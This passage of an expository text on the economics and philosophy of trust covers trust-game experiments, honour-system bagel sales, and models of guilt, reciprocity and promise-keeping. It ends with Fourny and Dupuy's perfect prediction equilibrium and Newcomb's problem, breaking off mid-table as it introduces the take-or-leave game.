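This result bears on Osborne's suggestion that bakers could learn from lost loaves not to give. The new first movers had seen a record of other people's losses, and 25 of the 28 still sent money. They learned from that record that a fair number of people repay, though one page of results is not the long experience Osborne had in mind.

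In *Trust, Reciprocity, and Social History*, Ortmann, Fitzgerald and Boeing (2000) tried to make people think harder by presenting the information in several ways and using a questionnaire to prompt strategic reasoning. To their surprise, none of these changes reduced the amount invested. Earlier results that had shown a reduction did not hold up when they repeated the experiments.

Similarly, the chess players who reasoned backward without a mistake in the race to 100 still passed in the centipede game. A first mover who has worked out that a selfish partner would return nothing must still guess how many partners are selfish. Croson and Buchan asked first movers how much they expected to get back, and those who expected more had sent more. Peter should behave the same way when he is unsure about Mary.

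### Replications and other countries

Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, collected 162 replications of the investment game, with more than 23,000 participants. Culp and Schumacher (2011) report that senders usually send about half of their endowment and receivers return about 95% of the amount sent, and that many later studies confirmed this pattern.

Johnson and Mislin found that first movers sent less when the experimenters chose at random whom to pay or what to pay for, and when the partner was simulated. They also sent less in Africa than in North America. Second movers returned less if they were students, if they played both roles, or if the experimenters multiplied the money by a smaller number.

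Most experiments use students, so they may understate how often an ordinary customer would pay at the bakery. But they may also overstate it, because most of them triple the money, while a loaf that costs Peter 1 and is worth 2 to Mary only doubles it. A second mover who repays the sender in full keeps two thirds of what she received if the amount triples, but only half if it doubles.

Croson and Buchan ran the game with 186 economics and business students in China, Japan, South Korea and the United States. Assistants carried the money between rooms in envelopes, and the experimenter who recorded the amounts did not know whose they were. In this version the second mover could also return part of her own endowment. First movers sent about two thirds of what they had and got back roughly one and a half times what they sent. Of 92 second movers, 78 returned at least as much as they had been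 sent, and those who received more returned a larger share.

These students were more generous than the ones in Minnesota. Croson and Buchan think the American students sent more mainly because one treatment in their experiment let participants communicate. Conversation may also have made people more willing to repay, so the results are weaker evidence about strangers who never speak.

Men and women sent similar amounts, but women returned 37% of the money they held and men 29%. Women were also more likely to say they felt "extremely obligated" to return at least what they had received from their partner (57%, compared with 24% of men). The Japanese and Korean groups included very few women, but the difference also appeared in the Chinese and American data alone.

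Comparisons between countries are harder to interpret. Lin and Gelfand, in *Do Conceptualizations and Measures of Trust Reflect a WEIRD Bias?*, point out that more than 68% of the trust-game studies in Johnson and Mislin's analysis used people from North America or Europe, where 17% of the world's population lives. ("WEIRD" stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) They combine several international datasets and find that trust in strangers is higher in countries culturally closer to the United States. They argue that this partly reflects how trust is measured. In many societies people rely on long, committed relationships rather than on the goodwill of strangers, so someone who sends little money to an anonymous partner may trust her own associates completely.

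That is a good objection to ranking nations by how trusting they are, but it has less force for the baker's exchange, where the two people have no relationship to rely on. If anything, the work Lin and Gelfand review suggests that how people behave in an unenforced exchange depends on the enforcement they have known elsewhere. In one experiment in their review, participants first experienced simulated institutions that deterred corruption, and then trusted strangers more in a trust game.

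### A seller and a buyer

In the investment game a second mover can return any amount, whereas Mary either pays for her loaf or does not. Kevin McCabe and Vernon Smith published a yes-or-no version in 2000, which McCabe (2003), in *Reciprocity and Social Order*, describes. The first mover's payoff comes first:

```
First mover
 ├── stops ........................ ($10, $10)
 └── passes ── Second mover
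                ├── shares ........ ($15, $25)
                └── keeps it all .. ( $0, $40)
```

The economist Cary Deck, in *An experimental investigation of trust and sequential trade*, interprets this as a sale. The seller spends $10 to supply something worth $30 to the buyer, at a price of $15. Compared with no sale, the seller gains $5 if the buyer pays and loses $10 if she does not. The buyer gains $15 if she pays and $30 if she keeps her money. If both care only about money, they therefore rank the three outcomes as Peter and Mary do.

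The seller breaks even when two thirds of buyers pay, as with the loaf that costs 1 to bake and sells for 1.50.

McCabe and Smith had 24 pairs play the game once. Twelve of the sellers trusted the buyer, and nine of those 12 buyers paid. The trusting sellers ended with $11.25 on average, $1.25 more than if they had refused to deal. If one more buyer had kept the money, they would have averaged $10, the same as for refusing. Deck's summary of the later replications is that about half of sellers trusted and about two thirds of buyers paid. At that rate of payment, sellers earn no more on average by trusting than by refusing.

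McCabe and Smith also recruited 28 pairs of graduate students who had studied game theory at various universities, and had each pair play twice. In the first round, 75% of sellers trusted the buyer, and 76% of the trusted buyers paid. In the second round, 50% of sellers trusted the buyer, and 64% of the trusted buyers paid. Reputation models predict this decline. But most of the trusted buyers still paid in the second round, when they had nothing left to gain, even though they had all learned why game theory predicts that they would not.

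Some people are much less likely to pay than others. McCabe describes another experiment in which he and two colleagues gave about 1,200 first-year students a questionnaire that measures how readily a person treats others as tools. They later invited students with high, average and low scores to play a one-round trust game, without telling them why. High scorers trusted as often as anyone else when they moved first, but were twice as likely as others to keep all the money when they moved second. A baker's willingness to hand over bread is therefore poor evidence of whether he would pay as a customer.

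### When nobody can tell who paid

In McCabe and Smith's experiment, the buyers did not know their sellers, but the experimenters could see what each person did. Cox and Deck prevented this in *On the Nature of Reciprocal Motives*. Their participants sat behind partitions, and the experimenters left the room before the game appeared on the screens. Everyone later collected an envelope of money from a coded mailbox, using a key that had come in a sealed envelope. The payoffs were half as large as McCabe and Smith's, so a seller could keep $5 or risk it for $7.50.

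About as many sellers trusted as before, 17 out of 30, but only four of the 17 buyers paid. The trusting sellers averaged $1.76, when each could have kept $5 by not trusting. When Cox and Deck offered 30 other people the chance to give up their $5 with no prospect of a return, only two did, so the trusting sellers do not seem to have intended a gift.

To find the cause, Cox and Deck first repeated McCabe and Smith's experiment and got much the same result. They then restored the original payoffs but kept the stricter anonymity, and four of 14 buyers paid. The size of the payoffs therefore does not explain the change. Their sessions also had more participants than McCabe and Smith's, and they did not test whether the larger groups or the stricter anonymity mattered more.

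McCabe reports a similar effect in a simpler task, where people decide how much of $10 to give to a stranger. About 20% kept everything when the experimenter would know, compared with almost 60% when the experimenter could not find out. Many people who look generous in an experiment may be concerned about what the experimenter will think.

The *Trust games* meta-analysis, however, finds no significant effect of double-blind procedures on behaviour in the investment game, and 30 of 32 first movers sent money when Berg and colleagues used such a procedure. The findings conflict less than they appear to. Across Cox and Deck's two double-blind versions, eight of 31 buyers paid (26%). In the first Minnesota experiment, 11 or 12 of 28 second movers (published counts differ) returned more than their partners had sent, or around 40%. In both cases most second movers left the first mover no better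 off, and with groups this small the two rates may not really differ.

Behavior may also depend on whether players can make a partial payment. A second mover in the investment game can ease her conscience by returning a few dollars, but a buyer in the yes-or-no game has to pay the full price to do so.

A real bakery is more like the experiments with less secrecy, because Peter sees Mary's face as she leaves. But the double-blind experiments come closer to the game, because they remove the wish not to look dishonest as a reason for paying. In the game, Mary's payoffs already include any such wish.

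### What the first mover earns

The averages in these studies make it possible to work out how much came back for each dollar that a first mover gave up:

| Experiment | Could the experimenters tell who paid? | Money back per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Berg and colleagues, first 32 pairs | no | $0.90 |
| Berg and colleagues, 28 pairs who saw the earlier results | no | $1.21 |
| Croson and Buchan, four countries | no | about $1.50 |
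| McCabe and Smith, seller and buyer | yes | $1.13 |
| Cox and Deck, $5 at risk | no | $0.35 |
| Cox and Deck, $10 at risk | no | $0.43 |

The returns vary widely, and a first mover could not have known beforehand which group he was in. Ashraf et al. (2006) report in *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* that many studies have repeated the finding that people who trust lose money on average. They quote the economist Colin Camerer, who concluded from a survey of such experiments that a return to trust of around zero "seems fairly robust". They add that if people saw trusting only as a risky investment, they would keep making bad investments.

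The two halves of the prediction therefore fail in different ways. A second mover who pays gives up money for certain and gets none back, so no belief about the other player could make paying profitable. Many people pay anyway, and in some experiments most do. A first mover who sends money may just be betting that his partner will be one of them. He is often right, but his losses to partners who keep everything cancel most or all of his gains from the others. A baker who kept his loaf would be wrong to expect that no customer would pay, but in many of these experiments he would have earned at least as much as the bakers who gave theirs.

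The seller's prospects also depend on the price. If McCabe and Smith's seller asked for $20 instead of $15, he would break even when half the buyers paid. But each buyer would then gain $5 more by keeping her money, so fewer might pay.

Deck notes other ways these games differ from ordinary trade. The experimenter fixes the price, and each player knows exactly what the other stands to gain. A customer rarely knows what a loaf costs to bake, and Deck cites experiments in which people who saw only their own payoffs behaved more selfishly. In his own experiment, he let buyers and sellers bargain over the price for five minutes. He points out that a buyer who plans not to pay would accept any price, but has to haggle like an honest one to avoid suspicion.

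### Bagels on trust

Paul Feldman quit his job as an economist to sell bagels to office workers around Washington. Early in the morning he left bagels and cream cheese at each company, with a slotted box and a sign asking for $1 a bagel, and went away. ThinkAdvisor's *The Silver Lining* (2006) reports that within a few years he was delivering 8,400 bagels a week to 140 companies and earning as much as he had as an economist. He kept careful records, and Levitt's *White-Collar Crime Writ Small* (2006) is a case study of the business.

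Each bagel sale was a small version of the baker's exchange, in which the seller had already given and was not there to see whether the customer paid. Most customers paid, though *Bagels at work* reports that the payment rate declined to 87% over 20 years. At that rate, customers would not pay for about 1,100 bagels in a weekly delivery of 8,400. Going first was still profitable for Feldman as long as a bagel cost him less than 87 cents to buy and deliver, whereas in the laboratory it was often unprofitable.

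Bagel buyers had reasons to pay that Mary lacks. Colleagues might walk into the kitchen, and the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2004) suggests that people are probably less likely to take a bagel without paying when someone is watching. ThinkAdvisor reports that small businesses had payment rates 3% to 5% higher than large ones. That would fit this explanation, since people in a small office are more likely to know one another, but small offices may differ in other ways.

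Feldman also returned to the same offices, and he could stop serving one if too few people paid, which would leave everyone there without bagels. This gave each customer only a weak reason to pay, because one missing dollar would hardly affect Feldman's decision. Some customers may have paid out of habit, or because a dollar was too little to think about.

The 87% is also the share of the money due that was paid, not the share of customers who paid. Lawyers, Guns & Money points out that a few customers who left too much could hide others who left nothing, though it describes the problem as probably trivial. Finding out how many customers pay would still require watching them, which might change what they do.

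Feldman first collected the money in open baskets and coffee cans, but people stole from them. After he switched to closed boxes, only about one of his 7,000 boxes went missing each year. Some of the people who took a bagel without paying could presumably have taken the box too, but almost none did. They seem to have seen failing to pay a dollar as different from stealing money that others had paid.

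The payment rate also rose by about two percentage points after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and fell by about two in the week of Christmas. Around 13% of bagels went unpaid in an ordinary week, so the Christmas drop meant roughly 15% more unpaid bagels. The price and the box were the same as in other weeks, so a fixed preference for honesty cannot explain the difference.

Other employers have tried a similar system with whole meals. *Bagels at work* describes companies that removed the cashiers from their staff restaurants. At first people paid as reliably as before, and in some places they paid more. Later they paid less reliably, and some of the companies reversed the decision.

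## Explaining honest payment by what people care about (1993–2026)

Many buyers in the laboratory paid even though nothing could make them pay. Most economists conclude that the experimenters got the payoffs wrong by assuming that players care only about their own money, not that backward induction is wrong. Cox (2004), in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, defends game theory this way and criticises colleagues who had presented such experiments as a contest that game theory lost.

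Applying this defence to the bakery means treating Fourny's figures as material gains, so Mary gains 2 from a free loaf and 1 from a loaf she pays for. If she pays, something else she cares about must be worth at least the 1 she gives up. Economists have proposed several possibilities, which give different predictions about when she would pay.

### Disliking unequal results

In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed that people dislike having more than others as well as having less. In their theory, a person who is ahead subtracts *b* times the gap from her own gain, and a person who is behind subtracts *a* times the gap. If Mary pays, she and Peter both have 1, so paying is worth 1 to her. If she walks off, she has 2 and he has −1, so the gap is 3 and walking off is worth 2 − 3*b* to her. She pays if 1 is at least 2 − 3*b*, that is, if *b* is at least one third.

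The loaf costs 1 to bake, is worth 2 to the buyer and sells for 1.50. The buyer gains only 0.50 if she pays, so *b* must be at least 0.5.

Peter's dislike of inequality makes him more cautious. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that being behind bothers people at least as much as being ahead. If *a* is one third, an unpaid loaf is worth −1 − 3 × ⅓ = −2 to Peter. He then needs the chance that Mary will pay to be at least two thirds, instead of one half.

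In this theory, only the amounts people end up with matter. Mary would pay just as readily if a delivery boy had left Peter's loaf on her doorstep by mistake. A promise to pay would make no difference either, because it does not change those amounts.

### Guilt at letting Peter down

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed that people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Suppose Mary thinks that Peter put the chance of payment at *q* when he gave her the loaf. In that case, he expected to gain 2*q* − 1 on average. If she walks off, he gets −1, which is 2*q* less than he expected. Let *g* be the guilt she feels for each unit of that shortfall. Walking off is worth 2 − 2*gq* to her and paying is worth 1, so she pays if 2*gq* is at least 1.

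Her choice therefore depends on what she thinks Peter expected. She might pay a baker who expected the money but cheat one who assumed he would never get it. Theorists call this a *psychological game* because the payoffs depend on the players' beliefs as well as their moves.

If Peter cares only about his own gain, he gives Mary the loaf only when *q* is at least one half, so once she has it, she can infer that *q* is at least that high.

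| Mary's sensitivity to guilt, *g* | What she does with the loaf in her hands |
|---|---|
| below ½ | keeps her money, even if Peter was certain she would pay |
| from ½ up to 1 | pays only if she thinks Peter was confident enough |
| 1 or more | pays, because the gift shows that *q* was at least ½ |

If Peter knows that Mary's *g* is above 1, he can safely give her the loaf. This reasoning is forward induction, which did not help when Mary had ordinary payoffs. It helps here because she cares about what Peter expects, and his gift reveals that.

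For values of *g* between ½ and 1, two patterns can sustain themselves. In one, bakers expect payment, and customers pay because they would feel guilty about cheating. In the other, bakers expect to be cheated and keep their bread. Backward induction cannot choose between them because it begins by settling Mary's last choice, which depends on what Peter was thinking when he made the first one. So if guilt is the reason people pay, correcting the payoffs is not enough to make backward induction work as before.

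### Returning a kindness

Mary might instead pay because Peter has been kind to her. Matthew Rabin published the best-known model of this motive in 1993. *Reciprocity and the Paradox of Trust in psychological game theory* (Isoni and Sugden, 2018) applies Rabin's model to a game that is identical to the baker's exchange except that the second mover gets 3 for cheating instead of 2.

Rabin judges Peter's kindness by the results Peter believes he is choosing between. If Peter expects Mary to keep her money, he is choosing between (0,0) and (−1,2). Giving is then kind, because he accepts a loss so that she can gain. If he is sure that she will pay, he is choosing between (0,0) and (1,1). Giving is then better for both of them and refusing would be spiteful, so in Rabin's model the gift is neither kind nor unkind. Mary therefore has no kindness to return and keeps her money.

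Therefore, if Peter gives because he is certain he will be paid, he is mistaken. Isoni and Sugden call this the *paradox of trust*. Rabin had noticed a version of it and suggested that a wish to reward trust might be a separate emotion that his model left out.

Isoni and Sugden do not think the model misdescribes kindness. They imagine a worker whose employer pays her more than he has to. She reasons that he expected the extra pay to make her work harder, so he was pursuing profit and she may pursue her own interest too. Her attitude is unattractive but believable.

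Two later models lead to the same paradox. A third, which Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger published in 2004, avoids it by measuring kindness differently. It compares what Peter gives Mary with the midpoint between the most and the least he could reasonably have given her. Keeping the loaf counts as reasonable, whatever he expected her to do, because she might have cheated him. The midpoint between 0 and 1 is ½, so a gift that brings her 1 is kind.

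Isoni and Sugden object that this standard depends on options nobody would use. Suppose Mary would do best by paying, and Peter knows it. His gift counts as kind if her refusal to pay would leave him with 0.5 and her with −0.5, but not if it would leave them both with 0.5. She pays in both cases, so it is hard to see why a higher payoff for her from refusing should make him less kind.

They think Mary's motive is *reciprocal cooperation*, an idea close to Sugden's team reasoning. She pays because Peter has done his part and paying is her part. His hope of profit is compatible with this motive, since both sides are supposed to gain from a trade. The motive does not imply that she would pay for a loaf left on her doorstep by mistake.

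### Customs, roles and duties

In all these theories Mary responds only to Peter, but she may also care about what customers in general do. Anderlini and Terlizzese (2017), in *Equilibrium trust*, point out that few sales use a rotating tray with the money on one side and the goods on the other. In their model, a person's dislike of cheating has two parts. One differs from person to person, and the other is larger when fewer people cheat.

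Suppose a customer saves 1 by walking off without paying. Of every 100 customers, 20 have a personal cost of cheating of 1.2, 60 have a cost of 0.5 and 20 have none. Cheating also carries a social cost for everyone, equal to 0.8 times the share of customers who pay. If 80% pay, the social cost is 0.64 and the middle group's total cost is 1.14. That is more than they would save by cheating, so they pay and the share stays at 80%. If only 20% pay, the social cost is 0.16 and the middle group's total is 0.66, so they cheat and the share stays at 20%. Bakers might therefore dare to give in one town but not in another with the same kinds of people.

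Researchers can also use the model to investigate why trust differs between places. Anderlini and Terlizzese let the first mover choose the size of the deal. If two societies are alike except that one has settled into the more trusting pattern, individual deals must be smaller there. If the more trusting society instead has larger deals, the two must differ in some other way, such as how much people mind cheating.

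A customer might also ask what would happen if everyone acted as she does. *Moral motivations in sequential buyer-seller interactions with adverse selection* (Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2023) studies traders who choose a plan before they know whether they will be the buyer or the seller. They give some weight *k* to what they would get if the other person followed the same plan, and the remaining weight to what they expect to get. In this model, a sale goes through automatically once the seller accepts the price, so nobody can default. The moral concern instead makes it easier to trade good-quality products when only the seller knows their quality.

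In the bakery, a person who is equally likely to be baker or customer gets 1 if everyone gives and pays, and an average of (−1 + 2)/2 = ½ if everyone gives and nobody pays. Paying is therefore worth ½ more by the moral standard. It also lowers her own average payoff by ½, because she loses 1 when she is the customer. These amounts are equal, so with these preferences she pays if *k* is at least one half.

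With the loaf that sells for 1.50, however, someone who might be either the buyer or the seller averages ½ whether everyone pays or nobody does, because payment only moves money from one side to the other. She therefore has a moral reason to hand over bread but not to pay for it.

Peter may also have a sense of duty. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue that people often trust strangers because they feel they should. In two of their studies, the first mover could keep $5 or pass it on. If he passed it on, the partner received $20 and could return $10 or keep everything.

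| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance of repayment that people expected | 45% | 59% |
| Average chance they required to risk $5 for $10 in a lottery | 62% | 75% |
| Share who should have trusted, given their own answers | 30% | 30% |
| Share who trusted | 64% | 56% |
| Share of partners who repaid | 79% | 90% |

Dunning and colleagues suggest that refusing to trust feels like an insult to the other person's character. They later gave people two games with the same payoffs. In one, the partner chose after seeing the first mover's choice, and in the other both chose at once. In two studies, 63% and 56% of first movers trusted their partner when the partner chose second, compared with 31% and 36% when both chose at once. People were somewhat more optimistic about a partner who chose second, but they found that this explained only part of the gap.

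This evidence concerns Peter's gift rather than Mary's payment. When Dunning and colleagues made decisions completely private, people trusted as often as before but repaid less often. The felt duty to trust therefore seems to depend less on being observed than the willingness to repay does.

### Whether being trusted matters

The basic investment game doesn't show why a second mover returns money. She may be repaying trust, or perhaps she would have shared the money anyway. Cox separated these motives by comparing three groups.

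1. 32 pairs played the ordinary investment game.
2. In 30 other pairs, the second mover could not return anything. Whatever the first mover sent was a gift, so any extra money sent in the ordinary game reflects trust.
3. In another 32 pairs, the first mover made no decision. The experimenters gave both people the amounts that pairs in the ordinary game had held after the money was sent. The second mover could then return money but had nobody's trust to repay.

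In an earlier experiment, first movers sent less when second movers could not return anything, and second movers returned less when their partners had not chosen to send the money. Drucker, Horn and colleagues (2026), in *How to Identify Trust and Reciprocity*, repeated the experiment online with American adults who were not recruited through a university. They confirmed the result for first movers, but second movers who received money automatically did not return significantly less than those whose partners had chosen to send it.

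The difference may come from how distant the participants feel from one another. Cox and Deck also concluded that this distance affects whether people repay a favour. Strangers online may feel more distant than students who have come to the same laboratory.

Ashraf et al. had 359 students in Russia, South Africa and the United States each play several games, to compare each person's choices across them. In a *dictator game*, each student divided money with someone who had no say, which measured unconditional kindness. The students also played the investment game, in which second movers decided how much they would return for every amount they might receive.

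Students who split the money equally in the dictator game returned about 15 percentage points more of what they received than those who kept everything. Second movers also returned a larger share when they received more. Someone who only wants a particular split has to return more when she has received more, and once Ashraf et al. allowed for this, they found no remaining evidence of gratitude.

Expectations mattered more to the first movers, but only 36% of those who sent money expected a profit, and 38% expected a loss. The researchers concluded that people get some satisfaction from trusting and being kind, so a first mover who loses money may still be doing what he prefers.

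If people repay mainly out of unconditional kindness, Mary pays because she is kind, and Peter's trust has little to do with it. He can still profit by giving to kind customers, but his gift will not make other customers honest.

### Why people keep promises

Promises provide a sharper test of these motives, because they change what people expect without changing the material payoffs. If Peter believes Mary's promise, *q* rises. This gives Mary more reason to pay if she wants to avoid guilt, but less if she wants to return kindness, because a baker who is sure he will be paid is doing her no favour.

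Charness and Dufwenberg tested this in a game where the first mover could end the game with $5 for each player or let the second mover choose. The second mover could keep $14 and leave the first mover nothing, or take $10 and give the first mover a five-in-six chance of $12. A first mover who got nothing therefore couldn't tell whether he had been cheated or unlucky. In some sessions the second mover could first write the first mover a message. In other sessions, ending the game paid each player $7 instead of $5.

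| | No messages | Second mover could write |
|---|---|---|
| $5 each for ending it: first movers who trusted | 56% | 74% |
| $5 each for ending it: second movers who cooperated | 44% | 67% |
| $7 each for ending it: first movers who trusted | 23% | 47% |
| $7 each for ending it: second movers who cooperated | 25% | 49% |

Nonbinding promises from the second mover increased cooperation, but messages from the first mover did not. In the $7 version, 83% of second movers who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 16% of those who could write but made no promise. At those rates, a first mover would have earned $8.33 on average by trusting someone who had promised and $1.60 by trusting someone who had not, so taking promises into account would have served first movers well.

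The second movers who cooperated also believed that first movers expected more of them. In the $5 version with messages, cooperators thought first movers put the chance of cooperation at 73% on average, while those who cheated thought 45%. This is consistent with people cooperating to avoid guilt. But people who intend to cooperate may assume that others can see their intention, in which case the choice produces the belief. Charness and Dufwenberg acknowledge that they could not rule this out.

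Concern about what the experimenters would think does not seem to explain the result. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a version of the experiment in which the experimenters could not tell who had done what, and its results were statistically indistinguishable from the original ones.

Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) separates guilt from a wish to keep one's word. He had 192 students in Jena exchange messages in pairs, and most promised to cooperate. One student in each pair, picked at random, then had to choose between the same options as Charness and Dufwenberg's second movers. Before choosing, half of these students were given a new partner. They knew about the switch and could read the messages their new partner had received, but the new partner did not know about the switch.

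It is as if Mary were sent to another bakery, where the owner expects payment because a different customer promised it. If she leaves without paying, he will be just as disappointed as Peter would be, but she will not have broken a promise to him.

Of the students who had made a promise, 73% cooperated when they kept the same partner, and 54% did when they were given a new partner who had received someone else's promise. The two groups gave similar estimates of what their partners expected, 0.80 and 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the new partner had received no promise, the estimate fell to 0.62, but cooperation hardly changed, at 52%.

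So people keep promises largely because they made them, and guilt about disappointed expectations cannot explain the difference between 73% and 54%. Promises don't fully explain cooperation either, since about half the students cooperated with someone they had promised nothing.

The form of the message matters too. *Broken Promises* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2008) reports a later experiment in which second movers could send only a ready-made promise or nothing. People behaved much as they had when no messages were possible. *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (Ben-Ner, Putterman and Ren) describes an investment game in which both players could communicate beforehand. Some pairs could exchange only proposed amounts, while others could also write to each other. Proposals alone helped somewhat, but words had a larger and more consistent effect. Most second movers kept to what they had agreed, and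 those who had given an explicit assurance in words were more trustworthy on average.

Peter would therefore do better to let Mary promise in her own words to pay than to have her tick a box. A simple dislike of lying does not explain this, because a ready-made promise is just as false if she breaks it.

### Explanation or redescription

If Mary pays and an economist then says she must dislike inequality, he has only described her payment in other words. To explain it, he needs a theory that also predicts when she would not pay. The theories above do this, because they make different predictions about cases that experimenters can create.

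| Motive for paying | Peter did not choose to give her the loaf | She promised and he believed her | Another customer's promise made him expect payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dislike of being ahead | no change | no change | no change |
| Guilt | less likely, if he expected nothing | more likely | more likely |
| Returning kindness | less likely | less likely | less likely |
| Keeping her own word | no effect without a promise | more likely | no change |
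| What experimenters found | results differ | more likely | no clear change |

No single motive fits every result, and people probably differ in their motives. This endangers the defence, because economists who can choose a different motive for each experiment can again explain any result. They can avoid this by measuring a person's preferences in one situation and using them to predict what that person does in another.

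The measurements so far predict only part of what people do. In Ashraf et al., background characteristics such as age, sex and country accounted for about 7% of the variation in the share of money that second movers returned. Adding what they had given away in the dictator game raised this to 18%, and adding the amount received raised it to 24%. The personality questionnaire that McCabe and his colleagues gave to students also identified people who were more likely to keep everything. The dictator game and the questionnaire are both separate from the exchange they help predict, so using them to explain payment is not circular.

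Under this defence, the original prediction still applies to a customer who, all things considered, prefers the free loaf. To test it, an experimenter would have to identify such a customer before she reached the counter. These measures can't do that reliably because they leave about three quarters of the variation unexplained.

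## Dropping the assumption that the past is independent of the choice (1992–2026)

Economists who change the payoffs can explain why many customers pay, but not why a customer should pay if, all things considered, she prefers the free loaf. Ghislain Fourny and the French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy argue that she does have a reason to pay. They keep her payoffs the same and reject counterfactual independence, the assumption that Peter would have given her the loaf whatever she now chooses.

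### What the assumption says

Fourny defines it using sentences of the form "if *A* were true, *Q* would be true", which he writes *A* > *Q*. Let *Q* be any fact about the past, and let *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on stand for the choices a player could make now. The past is counterfactually independent of her choice if, for every *i*,

*Q* is true if and only if *A*ᵢ > *Q* is true.

If *Q* is the fact that Peter gave Mary the loaf, the definition requires that he would have given it whether she was going to pay or walk off.

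Whether such a sentence is true depends on what we hold fixed when we imagine a different choice. The philosopher David Lewis proposed finding the possible world most like ours in which *A* is true, and checking whether *Q* is true there. The standard derivation holds the past fixed, so in the nearest world where Mary means to walk off, Peter has still given her the loaf. Fourny instead holds fixed that Peter predicts her correctly, so Peter would have foreseen that she would not pay and kept his loaf.

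Fourny agrees that Mary's payment cannot cause a gift that came before it, so the gift is *causally* independent of the payment. But he argues that two events can depend on each other even when neither causes the other. In his example from quantum physics, two physicists who are far apart each measure one of a pair of particles prepared together. If they measure along the same axis, they always get the same result. Fourny concludes that if one had got the opposite result, the other would have too, although no signal could have passed between them.

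The example makes dependence without causation credible, but it doesn't show that Peter's gift depends on Mary's payment in this way. Physicists accept the link between the particles because they know how to prepare such pairs and have measured many of them. A link between the payment and the gift would also need evidence, which would have to come from how bakers decide whom to serve.

### Newcomb's problem

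Philosophers usually discuss this kind of link using Newcomb's problem. A player faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing $1,000,000 or nothing. She can take only the opaque box or both. Earlier, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that one, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. In Fourny's version, the predictor has been right in all 1,000 previous games.

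Under *causal decision theory*, a player judges a choice by what it would cause. Her choice cannot affect what is already in the box, so taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever the probability that the million is there. Under *evidential decision theory*, she judges a choice by what she should expect, given that she makes it. If she takes one box, she should expect to find the million. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (Fourny, 2017) proposes another theory, in which she considers what would have been in the box if she had chosen otherwise, assuming that the prediction would still have been correct.

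| | Opaque box only | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Causal decision theory | 1,000,000*p* | 1,000,000*p* + 1,000 |
| Evidential decision theory | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Fourny's theory | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The last two rows assume a perfect predictor, but the evidential argument also works with a much less accurate one. If the predictor is right with probability *a*, taking one box brings 1,000,000*a* on average and taking both brings 1,000 + 1,000,000(1 − *a*), so taking one box is better whenever *a* is above 50.05%.

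Mary can see the loaf before she decides whether to pay, whereas the player cannot see inside the opaque box. To match the bakery, both boxes would have to be transparent, and the player would have to see the million before choosing. The evidential argument for taking one box would then fail, because a player who sees the million is certain to get it even if she takes both. For the same reason, an evidential decision theorist holding the loaf compares a payoff of 2 for keeping her money with 1 for paying, and leaves without paying. Fourny's theory agrees with evidential decision theory about Newcomb's problem, but his Mary pays, because she still asks what Peter would have done if she had been going to keep her money.

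### From Dupuy's conjecture to a proof

In a 1992 discussion of Newcomb's problem, Dupuy argued that causal independence does not imply counterfactual independence. In *Temps et rationalité* (1994), he applied this to conduct that economists tend to call irrational, such as weakness of will or letting money already spent influence a decision. In each case he found an agent who treats herself as having power over the past and observes herself as if from outside. He defended such reasoning as rational and evidential, and argued that the backward induction paradox is a Newcomb problem. He concluded that two people can rationally exchange favours even when the promise to reciprocate is not credible.

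In two of his examples, a hidden *common cause* produces both the choice and the result. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that an inherited trait might lead people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If that were true, quitting would be evidence that a person lacked the trait, but it would not protect anyone from cancer. The sociologist Max Weber described Calvinists who believed that God had already chosen whom to save, and who worked hard to find signs that they were among the chosen.

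Many philosophers regard Fisher's smoker as a reason to reject evidential reasoning, and the bakery can be read the same way. Suppose Mary's honest character both shows in her face and leads her to pay, and Peter decides whether to serve her by looking at her face. If she walked off without paying just once, her face would have been the same and she would still have the loaf. Her payment would be evidence that she was the kind of customer Peter serves, but it would not be the reason he served her. Dupuy and Fourny therefore need Peter's prediction to depend on her actual decision, including any last-minute change of mind.

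In 2000 Dupuy described players who all foresee the same outcome and, by responding to what they foresee, bring it about. He had worked through only a few simple games, but he conjectured that suitable games always have exactly one such outcome, and that no other outcome is better for every player. In 2004 he, Fourny and Stéphane Reiche gave a general definition of this outcome, which they called the *perfect prediction equilibrium*, and proved the conjectures.

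### Two rules for discarding endings

Fourny and colleagues start at the first move and discard endings that could not happen if everyone foresaw them. They use two rules, which apply only at points they have already shown that play reaches:

1. *Preemption.* Discard an ending if the player who moves at that point has another action after which every remaining ending is better for him. If he foresaw the first ending, he would take the other action and prevent it.
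2. *Rational choice.* If every remaining ending after one action is better for the player than every remaining ending after the others, he takes that action. Discard the endings that the other actions lead to.

In the bakery, suppose everyone foresaw the outcome (−1,2). Peter would keep his loaf to get 0 instead, so (−1,2) would not happen, and the first rule discards it. The only outcome left after a gift is (1,1), so Peter now chooses between 0 for keeping the loaf and 1 for giving it. By the second rule he gives it, and Mary pays.

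A defender of backward induction also thinks that (−1,2) won't happen, because Peter won't give. But she objects to the next step of the argument, which treats an ending that won't happen as one that Mary couldn't choose. If Peter did hand over the loaf, Mary could still walk off with it. Fourny and colleagues answer that Mary rules this out herself, because she sees that walking off would contradict her having the loaf.

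The order of the steps also matters. Suppose we applied the first rule to Mary's move before Peter's. If everyone foresaw (1,1), Mary would do better to keep her money, so we would eliminate (1,1). Peter would then choose between 0 and −1, and the outcome would again be (0,0). The restriction to points that play reaches prevents this, because we have not yet shown that Mary will get to move. Honest trade therefore depends on both perfect foresight and the rule that reasoning starts with Peter.

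### The take-or-leave game

The same method works in longer games. In the take-or-leave game, a referee adds a dollar to a pot each turn, and the two players take turns either to take the pot, which ends the game, or to leave it. Fourny and colleagues adjust the loser's payoff so that there are no ties. A game with five turns might look like this, with Peter certain to take the pot on the fifth:

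| Turn | Who can take | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|---|
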